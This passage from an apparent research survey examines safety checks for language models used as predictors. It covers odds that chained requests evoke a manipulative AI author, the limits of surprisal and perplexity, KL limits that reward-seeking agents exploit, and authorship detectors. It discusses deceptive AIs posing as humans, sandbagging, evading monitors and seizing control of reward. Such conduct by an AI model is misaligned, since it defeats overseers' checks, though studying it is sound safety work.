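The obvious remedy is to find out the predictor's estimate first. Hubinger and colleagues think this should be possible for future events but could be much harder for counterfactual presents, which are versions of today's world that differ from the real one. The predictor can give a probability that a war will start next year, and people can later compare such forecasts with what happened. But if the request describes a war that started last year, the predictor already has plenty of text showing that there was none. If asked directly, it will give a probability close to zero,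 which doesn't show how surprising the war would have been beforehand or how the predictor would explain a text that says the war happened.

Users may not know which kind of prediction they are getting. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that models in 2023 mostly predicted counterfactual presents. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. It also often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. These judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

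The date the predictor assigns to a text matters a great deal for a large request. Ten years of research may be quite probable ten years from now, but if the predictor takes the text to exist today, it needs an unlikely explanation for how the research already exists. Developers could reduce this confusion by labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that users can ask for a specific future date. The predictor might also infer a more plausible explanation by itself, such as research being further along in the imagined present than in ours, which would limit how strange the request seems.

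A later date also gives a hostile AI more time to appear. If the predictor assigns a 1% probability to one emerging each year, the cumulative probability is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. This adds to the risk that one already exists. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend fitting as much work as possible into each request before this second risk becomes serious.

### Chains of requests

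A single request with a natural probability of one half only doubles the odds of a manipulative AI. But if a project has ten such steps, and the user includes the successful result of each in the request for the next, the final text contains ten successes. Their combined natural probability is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the odds of a manipulative AI grow 1,024-fold. If the prior odds were 1 in 10,000, the risk reaches about 9%, and four more steps would raise it to 62%.

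If the ten steps do not depend on one another, the user can run them separately. Each run carries a 0.02% risk, for a total of about 0.2%. A check that scores each step on its own would pass both projects, even though the chain is more than forty times as risky by the end, so the check has to keep a running total for a chain.

The total is easier to track using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, because the surprisals of successive steps add up. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit. Prior odds of 1 in 10,000 correspond to 13.3 bits, so the hostile explanation becomes as likely as the alternative once the steps' surprisals reach that total. This takes 88 steps if each has a probability of 90%, but only four if each has a probability of 10%. Each probability has to take the earlier successes into account. A team that has solved three hard problems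 will probably solve a fourth, so a chain of related steps may have a lower total surprisal than separate estimates suggest.

Feeding a language model's output back to it is not dangerous in itself, since the model already does this with each word it writes. When an ideal predictor samples a continuation from its own predictions, reading that continuation does not, on average, change the probability it assigns to a hostile author, because the continuations that raise this probability balance those that lower it. The probability rises when the user adds improbable text of their own.

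Users often make a chain of requests more improbable by keeping only the best results. Picking the best of ten drafts can make a rare outcome up to ten times as likely, and doing so twice in a row can make a rare pair of outcomes up to a hundred times as likely. Quantilizers have a similar weakness, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that they behave poorly in repeated games. Users also make the chain more improbable by changing the date, for example when the next request presents a predicted year of research as already finished.

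Chains of requests cause other problems too. If a predictor recognises earlier text as its own, it may conclude that it is predicting itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any output would then count as a correct prediction, so no one could know in advance what it would write. A model with aims of its own might choose early answers that make later ones easier to predict. Training the model on the finished chain adds AI-written text to its training data, which makes the model more likely to predict an AI author in every later request. Lucassen and Hubinger list how to chain requests safely as an open question.

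### When splitting a project reduces the risk

Splitting a project into separate runs does not always help, as a two-part example from Lucassen and Hubinger shows. Let *O* be the prior odds of a manipulative AI, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the natural probabilities of two independent parts. One request for both parts is free of manipulation with probability

1 / (1 + O/(x₁x₂)),

and two separate requests are both free of it with probability

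1 / [(1 + O/x₁)(1 + O/x₂)].

Separate requests are safer only if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *O* is less than 1, so both parts have to be fairly improbable. Suppose the predictor assigns a 90% probability to a natural world. If each part has a probability of 10%, splitting the request raises the chance of a good outcome from 8% to 22%. If one part has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, splitting lowers it slightly, from 45% to 42%. The more probable part adds almost no improbability to a combined request, but requesting it separately gives a manipulative author another opportunity.

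The same model implies that asking for the whole solution is safer than asking for one part and having people do the other, a result that Lucassen and Hubinger themselves call strange. It follows from the assumption that people get one attempt at their part and lose everything if they fail. If they can keep trying until the easy part works, only the request for the hard part carries a risk, and that request has a 47% chance of going well, compared with 45% for the combined request. Most proposals for splitting up work do let people try again, so the result is only a weak objection to them.

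### Many separate runs

A large project may need thousands of requests, so even small risks add up. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each run independently has a probability *p* of producing a deceptive author, people can do only about 1/*p* runs before they should expect to get one. At a risk of 0.02% per run, that is 5,000 runs, and the chance of at least one deceptive author in 5,000 runs is 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the user would have to stop after about 50 runs.

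*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies the same mathematics to current chatbots. It treats each answer to a prompt as an independent draw with probability *p* of being unsafe, and predicts a lower bound on the number of draws until the first unsafe answer. One test used 100,000 artificial prompts, 90% of which had a high chance of an unsafe answer, and drew 500 outputs for each training example. With the best method of allocating samples, the bound was correct for close to the intended 90% of prompts.

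This approach works because people can collect and recognise unsafe answers, but a deceptive author's answers may look perfectly good, and the first one may already do the damage. Small risks are also hard to detect. If each run had a 0.02% chance of producing an unsafe answer, 500 samples would contain one only about 10% of the time.

Repeated runs add less risk if their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the user is uncertain whether deceptive AIs are common in the world being predicted, but the predictor is not. Then either every run has a deceptive author or none does. If the user puts the chance that every run does at 0.02%, the total risk is 0.02% whether there is one run or 5,000. Lucassen and Hubinger expect some correlation of this kind, because a good predictor should be less uncertain about the world than its users are. But a manipulative AI could weaken the correlation by leaving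 no trace on the internet. The predictor would then remain uncertain whether the AI existed, and each run could turn out differently.

Correlation also determines whether comparing answers helps. If three independent runs each have a 1% risk, a majority vote goes wrong only when at least two have a deceptive author, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest such votes, provided that a single bad answer is not already a catastrophe. Many runs are safest when they are perfectly correlated, but a vote is then useless, because the runs have either all deceptive authors or none.

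### Increasing the difficulty step by step

The odds rule also shows a drawback of Hubinger and colleagues' ladder procedure, in which a user tries ever less probable requests until the output stops improving. The user might attribute the work first to a competent graduate student, then to a leading researcher, and later to an excellent team with five years to work on it.

Suppose four requests have natural probabilities of 1 in 2, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. At prior odds of 1 in 10,000, one sample from each carries a risk of 0.02%, 0.1%, 1% and 9%. If quality levels off at the second request, the user finds out only by trying the third, which is ten times as risky. Smaller steps would reduce this overshoot, but the differences in quality would also be smaller, so the user would need more samples to detect them. Fifty independent samples at the third request would carry a total risk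 of about 39%. Estimating where quality levels off is therefore safer on tasks with known answers, which a program can mark without anybody reading the text.

The procedure finds the limit of the predictor's ability, which may be well above the level at which requests are safe. With a weak model, quality soon stops improving, so the user stops early. With a very capable model, quality may keep rising long after an AI has become the most likely author, perhaps because the likely author is an AI. The user therefore also needs to set a minimum natural probability in advance, using the odds rule, and stop when it is reached.

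Even a plateau in quality can mislead, because the model may be imitating an AI that is posing as a human researcher and would have reason to write no better than one. When several requests on the ladder give equally good work, the user should go back to the most probable one instead of continuing with the last one tried.

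## What a predictor's likelihoods and perplexity reveal

The odds rule requires the probability that the predictor assigns to the requested situation. A predictor computes probabilities for all the text it reads, and anyone who can run the model can look them up before it generates any text. But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and it is hard to derive from them the probability of the situation that the words describe.

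### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …

The product soon becomes tiny, so people work with its logarithm, the log-probability. Surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed, so it adds up over tokens just as it does over the steps of a chain. Suppose a model reads "The proof is correct." and gives its five tokens these made-up probabilities:

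| Token | Probability, given the text before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| proof | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| is | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| correct | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The sentence has a surprisal of 18 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 262,144. The average is 3.6 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2 to the power of 3.6, or about 12. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, the average is 2.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and *e* to the power of 2.5 is also about 12. Developers call the average surprisal per token the log-perplexity or the loss.

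### Why surprisal is not natural probability

At prior odds of 1 in 10,000, the break-even point was 13.3 bits, and "The proof is correct." has a surprisal of 18 bits. A check that mistook surprisal for natural probability would therefore stop almost any request after one short sentence. Most of those 18 bits come from the choice of words. "The argument holds up" makes nearly the same claim but would have a different surprisal.

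Total surprisal also grows with length. A page of 1,000 tokens at 3.6 bits each comes to 3,600 bits, even if its content is ordinary. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but hides any single improbable claim. If a 500-token text averages 3 bits per token, replacing a typical token with one that has a surprisal of 20 bits raises the average by only about 0.03 bits.

Rare names and random strings raise surprisal for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A random password of twelve letters and digits adds about 71 bits to a text, though anyone can type one. Conversely, a fluent request for something impossible can have low surprisal. "Find the two prime factors of the following number" is a standard school exercise, so the sentence will be quite predictable to a model. If the number that follows is RSA-2048, the model may even have memorized its digits, because they have been on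 the internet for decades.

Scoring the output instead of the request does not help much. For a predictor that cannot factor RSA-2048, the first correct factor would have a surprisal of roughly 1,000 bits, but so would any random number of the same length. When the predictor writes the output itself, the surprisal will normally be unremarkable, because each token was sampled from the predictor's own probabilities. This remains true if it is imitating an AI, since its probabilities then reflect the kind of text an AI would write.

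Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, ran a small test of surprisal with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They measured the average surprisal per token of short snippets from several categories of prompt, five per category, and used strings of random tokens as a high-surprise control. Random strings are at the top of the scale but take no skill to produce, so high surprisal does not by itself indicate difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer describe the test as a qualitative diagnostic, and five prompts per category are too few to show whether surprisal rises with difficulty.

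Their main experiments give better evidence on that question, although they measure difficulty for AI agents, not people. For 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, a language model first wrote out its reasoning about the task. A second model read this reasoning, and the researchers recorded its entropy at each token, which is the expected surprisal before the token is seen. They used the entropy to rank the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means perfect agreement, the ranking scored 0.19 for familiar benchmarks and 0.14 for new ones. Ranking by the length of the task description alone scored 0.09 and 0.10, so entropy was only slightly better on new benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer also warn that averaging can hide a decisive condition late in a task.

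### Unfamiliar inputs that look likely

A more modest use of likelihood would be to flag requests unlike anything in the training data. Researchers long expected this to work, because a model that has learned what its data look like should give a low probability to anything else.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail completely as a test for unfamiliar inputs. They trained image models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. One model used 3.46 bits per pixel value on new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 on the house numbers. With 3,072 values per image, the house numbers were more probable by about 3,300 bits each. A model trained on clothing pictures likewise gave a higher probability to handwritten digits.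 The same thing happened in three families of models, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher probability to the animals and vehicles.

For one of these families, Nalisnick and colleagues traced much of the effect to variance: images whose pixel values vary less can score as more likely. The most probable outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a surprisal of about 51 bits. Typical sequences have about 88 bits each, but there are so many that one of them almost always comes up. An observer who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect that something was wrong with the coin.

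Text, like the run of 100 heads, can be probable without being typical. A page that repeats one line has very low surprisal after the first few repetitions, yet few people write such pages. A check for unfamiliar text would therefore have to flag surprisal that is too low as well as too high. It would still miss a strange request written in an ordinary style, because the request's surprisal would be in the normal range. The image models of 2018 were tiny by today's standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about current language models, but the distinction between probable and typical applies even to a perfect model.

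### Getting at the event instead of the wording

In principle, the probability that a text describes an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that describe it. If a sentence has ten places where the writer could equally well have used either of two words, it has 1,024 versions, and summing their probabilities removes the 10 bits of surprisal that came only from wording. A paragraph with fifty such places has about 10¹⁵ versions, far too many to score, even without reordering its sentences.

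The user can avoid the sum by giving the predictor a neutral opening, sampling many continuations and having a program count how many describe the event. This works for common events, but the user needs about 30,000 samples, none of which describe the event, to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 1 in 10,000. The program also has to recognise the event in any wording.

Estimating a predictor's odds on a claim takes little compute if we compare two versions of a text that differ only in that claim. If "The team found a proof" has a surprisal of 24 bits in some context and "The team found no proof" has 20, the effect of the shared wording mostly cancels out, leaving odds of 1 to 16 for a proof. These odds measure what people write, which can differ from what happens. News reports cover rare successes and leave out the many teams that failed, so a predictor of news reports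 will probably overestimate the odds of a proof.

The user could also ask for the probability in words, for example by starting a text with "The chance that mathematicians will prove this within a year is". A pure predictor continues with the figure it predicts the text's author would give, which may be a typical commentator's guess even if the predictor has a much better estimate of its own. A chatbot might report its own estimate, but its preferences can distort that, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted coin tosses. Checking whether an answer of 1 in 10,000 is accurate would also take tens of thousands of comparable cases.

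### Comparing a human-only model with a mixed one

Another way to cancel the wording is to score the same text with two models. One has learned only from human writing and the other from a mixture that includes AI writing. Let H(x) and A(x) be the probabilities of a text *x* under perfect models of human and AI writing, and let *a* be the share of AI writing in the mixture. The mixed model then gives

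M(x) = (1 − a) · H(x) + a · A(x),

and by Bayes' rule the probability that an AI wrote the text is

P(AI|x) = 1 − (1 − a) · H(x)/M(x).

If 30% of the mixture comes from AIs and both models assign a text the same probability, the formula gives a 30% chance that an AI wrote it, the same as the prior. If the mixed model assigns the text seven times the probability, the result is 90%. Length or odd wording doesn't change the result if it lowers the text's probability by the same factor under both models. The formula therefore gives a credence about authorship without prompting the predictor for one.

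Real models differ in more than the share of AI text in their training data, and even a small error of 0.02 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over 500 tokens, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 1,000. If the human-only model was trained only on older text, it will assign low probability to recent names and events, so a human reporter's article about last week will look AI-written.

A similar method for images shows how much such errors can matter. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests the ratio of an image's likelihoods under two models, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on distorted copies. The ratio should cancel what the photographs and copies have in common and leave what is distinctive about the photographs. The score is how often the ratio ranked a house number as stranger than a familiar photograph, so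 guessing would score 0.5. With one kind of distortion, the score was 0.995 when the house numbers had a fifth of their normal brightness and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal brightness. With another kind, it stayed between 0.65 and 0.96. So a ratio can work well, but its success may depend on an irrelevant feature that has not been tested.

Like any estimate of whether an AI wrote a text, even a perfect likelihood ratio does not distinguish harmless AIs from hostile ones. It would also miss a manipulative text that an AI wrote in a convincingly human style.

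### People as next-token predictors

How well people predict text is probably a poor human baseline for calibrating surprisal, because even small language models predict it better. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models that are now old. In one experiment, 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next token, making 18,530 guesses in all. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored only between 26% and 32%.

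Perplexity was harder to measure, since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people two tokens, one from the real text and one that a model had generated, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, they estimated a human perplexity well above that of GPT-2-small. This estimate is less reliable because participants had only eleven probabilities to choose from, some found the scoring hard to understand, and poor calibration raises perplexity even if a person understands the text well.

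The gap in the first experiment narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, so people's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it. Knowledge probably matters too. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge, and adds that good next-token predictors can still be poor at planning.

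Predicting text and writing it are largely separate skills, which is the most useful finding for a difficulty check. GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people but wrote much less coherently. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in phrasing no reader would care about. Models therefore passed the human level at prediction years before they could do most human work, so human-level prediction does not show where requests become too difficult.

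### Why likely behaviour may not be human behaviour

A check could also set an upper limit on surprisal, on the theory that anything a model of human behaviour rates as reasonably likely is something a human might do. Developers use a similar idea in reinforcement learning when they penalise a model for drifting from its base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this fails if the model of human behaviour is a Bayesian imitator, which weighs every explanation consistent with its data.

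The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the agent's drift from the imitator as the average evidence an observer would gain, from watching the agent act, that the actions came from the agent and not from the imitator. A small divergence from the imitator does not guarantee a small divergence from the person it imitates. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator assigns pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

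The argument has four premises. First, in a new situation, an imitator has to give meaningful probability to many actions that the person it imitates would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. Second, an agent that seeks reward can find those actions and make them much more likely. Third, strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, meaning a short computer program can describe them. Fourth, an imitator that follows Occam's razor is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues add that near-maximal reward is often a bad sign, since the surest way to obtain it may be to seize control of whatever produces the reward.

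Their proof makes this precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation as a program and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates the person well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and pursues reward from then on. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs, because they make the same predictions until then. An agent that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore accumulates at most about Δ bits of divergence in total over the rest of its life. If Δ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, even if the person would never make it.

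The extra instructions must specify the goal, the triggering event and a target score. The length of the training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events will already have occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

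Real models are not ideal imitators, so the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when a second model rated the student's replies as positive, and it had a fixed budget for its total divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

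With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not make the teacher completely silent, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats to move towards silence. Ten nats correspond to a probability of 1 in 22,026, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

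This supports the claim that a reward-seeking agent can exploit an imitator's tolerance for simple behaviour. It does not test whether the most rewarding strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earned. The failure was harmless, and the researchers used only a few agents, one of which they discarded because it learned too little.

The experiment also shows a weakness of averages. A budget of 20 nats is less than 0.1 nats per token over the whole transcript, which would hardly show up in a check on average surprisal. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget lowered the average further, but silence stayed as common or became more common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

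This matters more when some process is searching for unlikely outputs. Cohen and colleagues note that such simple behaviour would rarely appear in direct samples from the imitator, so a user who takes one sample from a base model faces little risk. The risk increases when the user keeps the best of many samples, and it is greatest for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, which includes nearly all the models people use now.

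Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any reasonably plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. As long as the true explanation is among them, no action can be more probable under this imitator than it is for the person, so any action within a surprisal limit for the imitator is also within that limit for the person. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Scoring a request with several models and keeping the lowest probability would be a crude approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

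### Perplexity as a measure of a whole model

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to agree on limits. They would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to one at about 0.76, and he expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.7.

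If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, scores of 0.99 and 0.76 correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Both are low because code is highly predictable. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. If another model handled "The proof is correct." as four tokens instead of five, the same 18 bits would average 4.5 per token instead of 3.6. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's test set and tokens. The blog thezvi quotes Microsoft's suggestion to count bits per byte of text instead, which would solve the token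 problem but not the test data problem.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, mainly that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

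| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories could use a pause to find better training methods. According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

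Pachocki had already listed the omission of advances outside pretraining as a limitation, so Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much can be concluded from a limit on perplexity. The figures support Kaplan's view for the period before 2026, when much of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining. Loss may have become more informative since then because it is falling quickly again.

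Neither perplexity nor a capability index can measure the difficulty of a single request, because each gives one number for the whole model. A model that scores 0.76 has the same score whether someone asks it for the capital of France or for the factors of RSA-2048. The score is an average over a fixed collection of code that contains neither request, so it would stay the same if every request became harder.

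Developers can still use these numbers to see when a check's settings are out of date. The same thousand tokens of typical code from OpenAI's test set have a surprisal of about 990 nats for GPT-3.5 and about 760 for the model with a loss of 0.76, so any limit on surprisal must be reset for each base model. If the capability index jumps while loss stays the same, as between GPT-4o and o3, the limit would not change much, but the model could do more harm if a bad request got through.

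## Asking the predictor whether a human or an AI is the author

Comparing a human-only model with a mixed one gives a credence that an AI wrote a text, but it requires a second model trained only on human writing. The user can get a credence from the predictor alone by adding a line such as "This article was written by" to the end of the text and reading the probabilities of the next words. If the words for a human author have a total probability of 6% and the words for an AI have 2%, the credence that an AI wrote the text is 2/(6 + 2), or 25%.

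The remaining 92% is a problem, because a byline can continue with any of thousands of names. Some names are ambiguous too, since Claude is both a first name and a chatbot. A question with only two answers is easier to score. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models that either a human or an AI had written a text, showed them the text, asked for a one-word answer and computed

log-odds = log P("AI") − log P("human").

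Laubrock added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, averaged over both orders of the two options, and excluded cases from the main comparisons if the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability.

A program can ask this question without anyone reading the text, so the check works on outputs as well as requests. For a request, it measures the probability the predictor assigns to an AI having written the user's text. Checking an output also covers the model's additions, and repeating the question after each paragraph would show where that probability starts to rise.

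### The first example and the experiments it suggested

The bland article by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, was an accidental early case of this check. Hubinger and colleagues saw the named author change from "an AI writer" to "Sophia" when the line about authorship moved from the end to the top. If moving the line changed only how much of the article came before it, the difference between the answers would reflect the evidence in the article. But they point out that such a line at the end may itself be typical of AI-written articles, in which case adding it raises the model's credence that an AI is the author. Adding the same line to articles known to be written by people would show how large this effect is.

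They also warned that fine-tuning may have biased the model's answer. When they repeated the prompts later, they got different outputs even at temperature zero, so the model had evidently changed.

They then proposed more careful experiments. In one, researchers would show a model an expert's and an amateur's demonstration of the same task and ask whether a human or an AI produced each, to see whether the answers depend on how good people and AIs currently are at that task. In another, they would tell the model that something very advanced, such as molecular nanotechnology, now exists, and ask who made it. In a third, they would measure how step-by-step reasoning changes the probability the model assigns to "this was written by an AI". They also wanted to know how well models distinguish human from AI text, and whether this changes when the model being tested wrote the text.

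The expert-and-amateur test and the nanotechnology test would reveal the most about difficulty, but no published study seems to have run either. Later research has mostly examined whether models can recognise AI writing, including their own.

### Why a model's answer may not be its credence

Laubrock ran the closest test of directly asking a model whether a human or an AI wrote a text, using six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. The scores can be read as how often a model leaned further towards "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one, where guessing gives 50%.

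On the textbook summaries, the base version of Gemma 3 12B did this about 88% of the time and the post-trained version about 68%. On the newspaper articles, Qwen3 8B fell from about 40% to 24%, so the post-trained version had the two kinds of text largely backwards. With identical prompts, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. This fits the worry that training a model to be an AI assistant distorts its answers about authorship. Some developers had released a version after each stage of post-training. In those models, the drop mostly came during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and later stages usually added little.

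The answers were also poor as probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the odds rule. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with the two options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. Laubrock then told the models what share of the texts came from AIs. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16, but it multiplied them by 1.2 to 4 in the base models and by 39 to about 56,000 in five of the six post-trained models.

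The models' internal states contained better information about authorship than their answers did. Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, and these ranked the texts correctly about 83% of the time for chat messages and at least 97% for the typical model on the other two collections. A check could use the internal states instead of the answer. But classifiers that only counted words did about as well, so the probes may have picked up little more than vocabulary. In several models, probes trained on the newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

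Retraining the model to answer this question had the same weakness. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook writing but became inverted on chat messages. A developer who retrains a model to correct the check on one kind of text may therefore break it on another.

Much larger models now answer this question well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on whether a human or an AI had written a document's prose and, separately, who had supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. All the leading models in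 this study had extensive post-training, so post-training does not prevent a capable model from answering correctly.

These models wrote out their evidence before giving a verdict, which differs from reading the verdict off the next-word prediction. Asking for explanations raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in judging whose ideas a text contained by more than ten points when an AI had written up a person's ideas. This is the closest published result to the proposed experiment on step-by-step reasoning, but it measures whether reasoning makes the verdict more accurate. A model that gets better at judging a finished text may still imitate the same author when it continues one.

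### How detectors of AI-written text work

Specialised detectors answer the same question without asking the predictor. Two well-known early methods use the probabilities that language models give to a text. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes many small changes to a passage and compares the probability of the original with the average for the altered versions:

score = log p(original) − average of log p(altered).

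A model tends to write passages to which it assigns a higher probability than close alternatives, so most changes to AI text lower the probability noticeably. Human writing is less likely to have this property, so changes usually lower its probability less.

Binoculars (Hans and colleagues, 2024) relies on AI text usually having low perplexity. An unusual subject raises perplexity whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so the method divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable a second model's predictions for the same text are under the first. A low ratio suggests an AI author. The method can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that it caught only about 15% of the non-English AI texts in their benchmark.

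Most of the strongest current detectors, such as the commercial Pangram, are trained on large collections of labelled human and AI writing. Their accuracy depends partly on how similar a new text is to those collections. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that detectors with excellent benchmark scores had learned patterns specific to the benchmark, and that the highest-scoring ones generalised worse than simpler detectors.

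None of these methods estimates whether a person could have produced the work. DetectGPT scores a text by comparing its wording with alternative wordings, so it would score a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way as a shopping list.

### Style and ability

A predictor may name an AI as the author because the work has a recognisable AI style or because it is too good for a person. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *IdeaLens* how heavily ordinary detectors rely on style. They trained two detectors on the same million labelled web documents. They gave ProseLens the documents themselves and IdeaLens only paraphrased outlines, which removed most of the original wording.

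They then had 17 computer science students and faculty members write 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the originals. They also had AI models write documents from detailed human outlines. The table gives the share of each kind of document that the detectors flagged as AI.

| Documents | Pangram 4 | ProseLens | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stories from which the outlines came | 100% | 100% | 96% |
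| Stories people wrote from those outlines | 8% | 0% | 68% |
| Documents AIs wrote from full human outlines | 92% | 87% | 7% |
| Human essays with minor AI corrections | 55% | 46% | 0.5% |

When a person retold a story, the plot stayed the same but Pangram's verdict usually changed. The last row matters for anyone who polishes a request with a chatbot, because the corrections can change the apparent author without making the task harder.

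Detecting ideas comes closer to what a difficulty check needs, but an AI's ideas can be ordinary. IdeaLens tends to flag numbers without enough context to check them and claims that go beyond their evidence, and it treats specific sources and discussion of open problems as human. The models that Desai and colleagues tested likewise cited precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. The invariant subspace proof consists almost entirely of such detail. People had failed to find it for decades, but if a mathematician rewrote it in their own words, both kinds of detector might well attribute it to a person, while probably still flagging GPT-3.5's dull essay.

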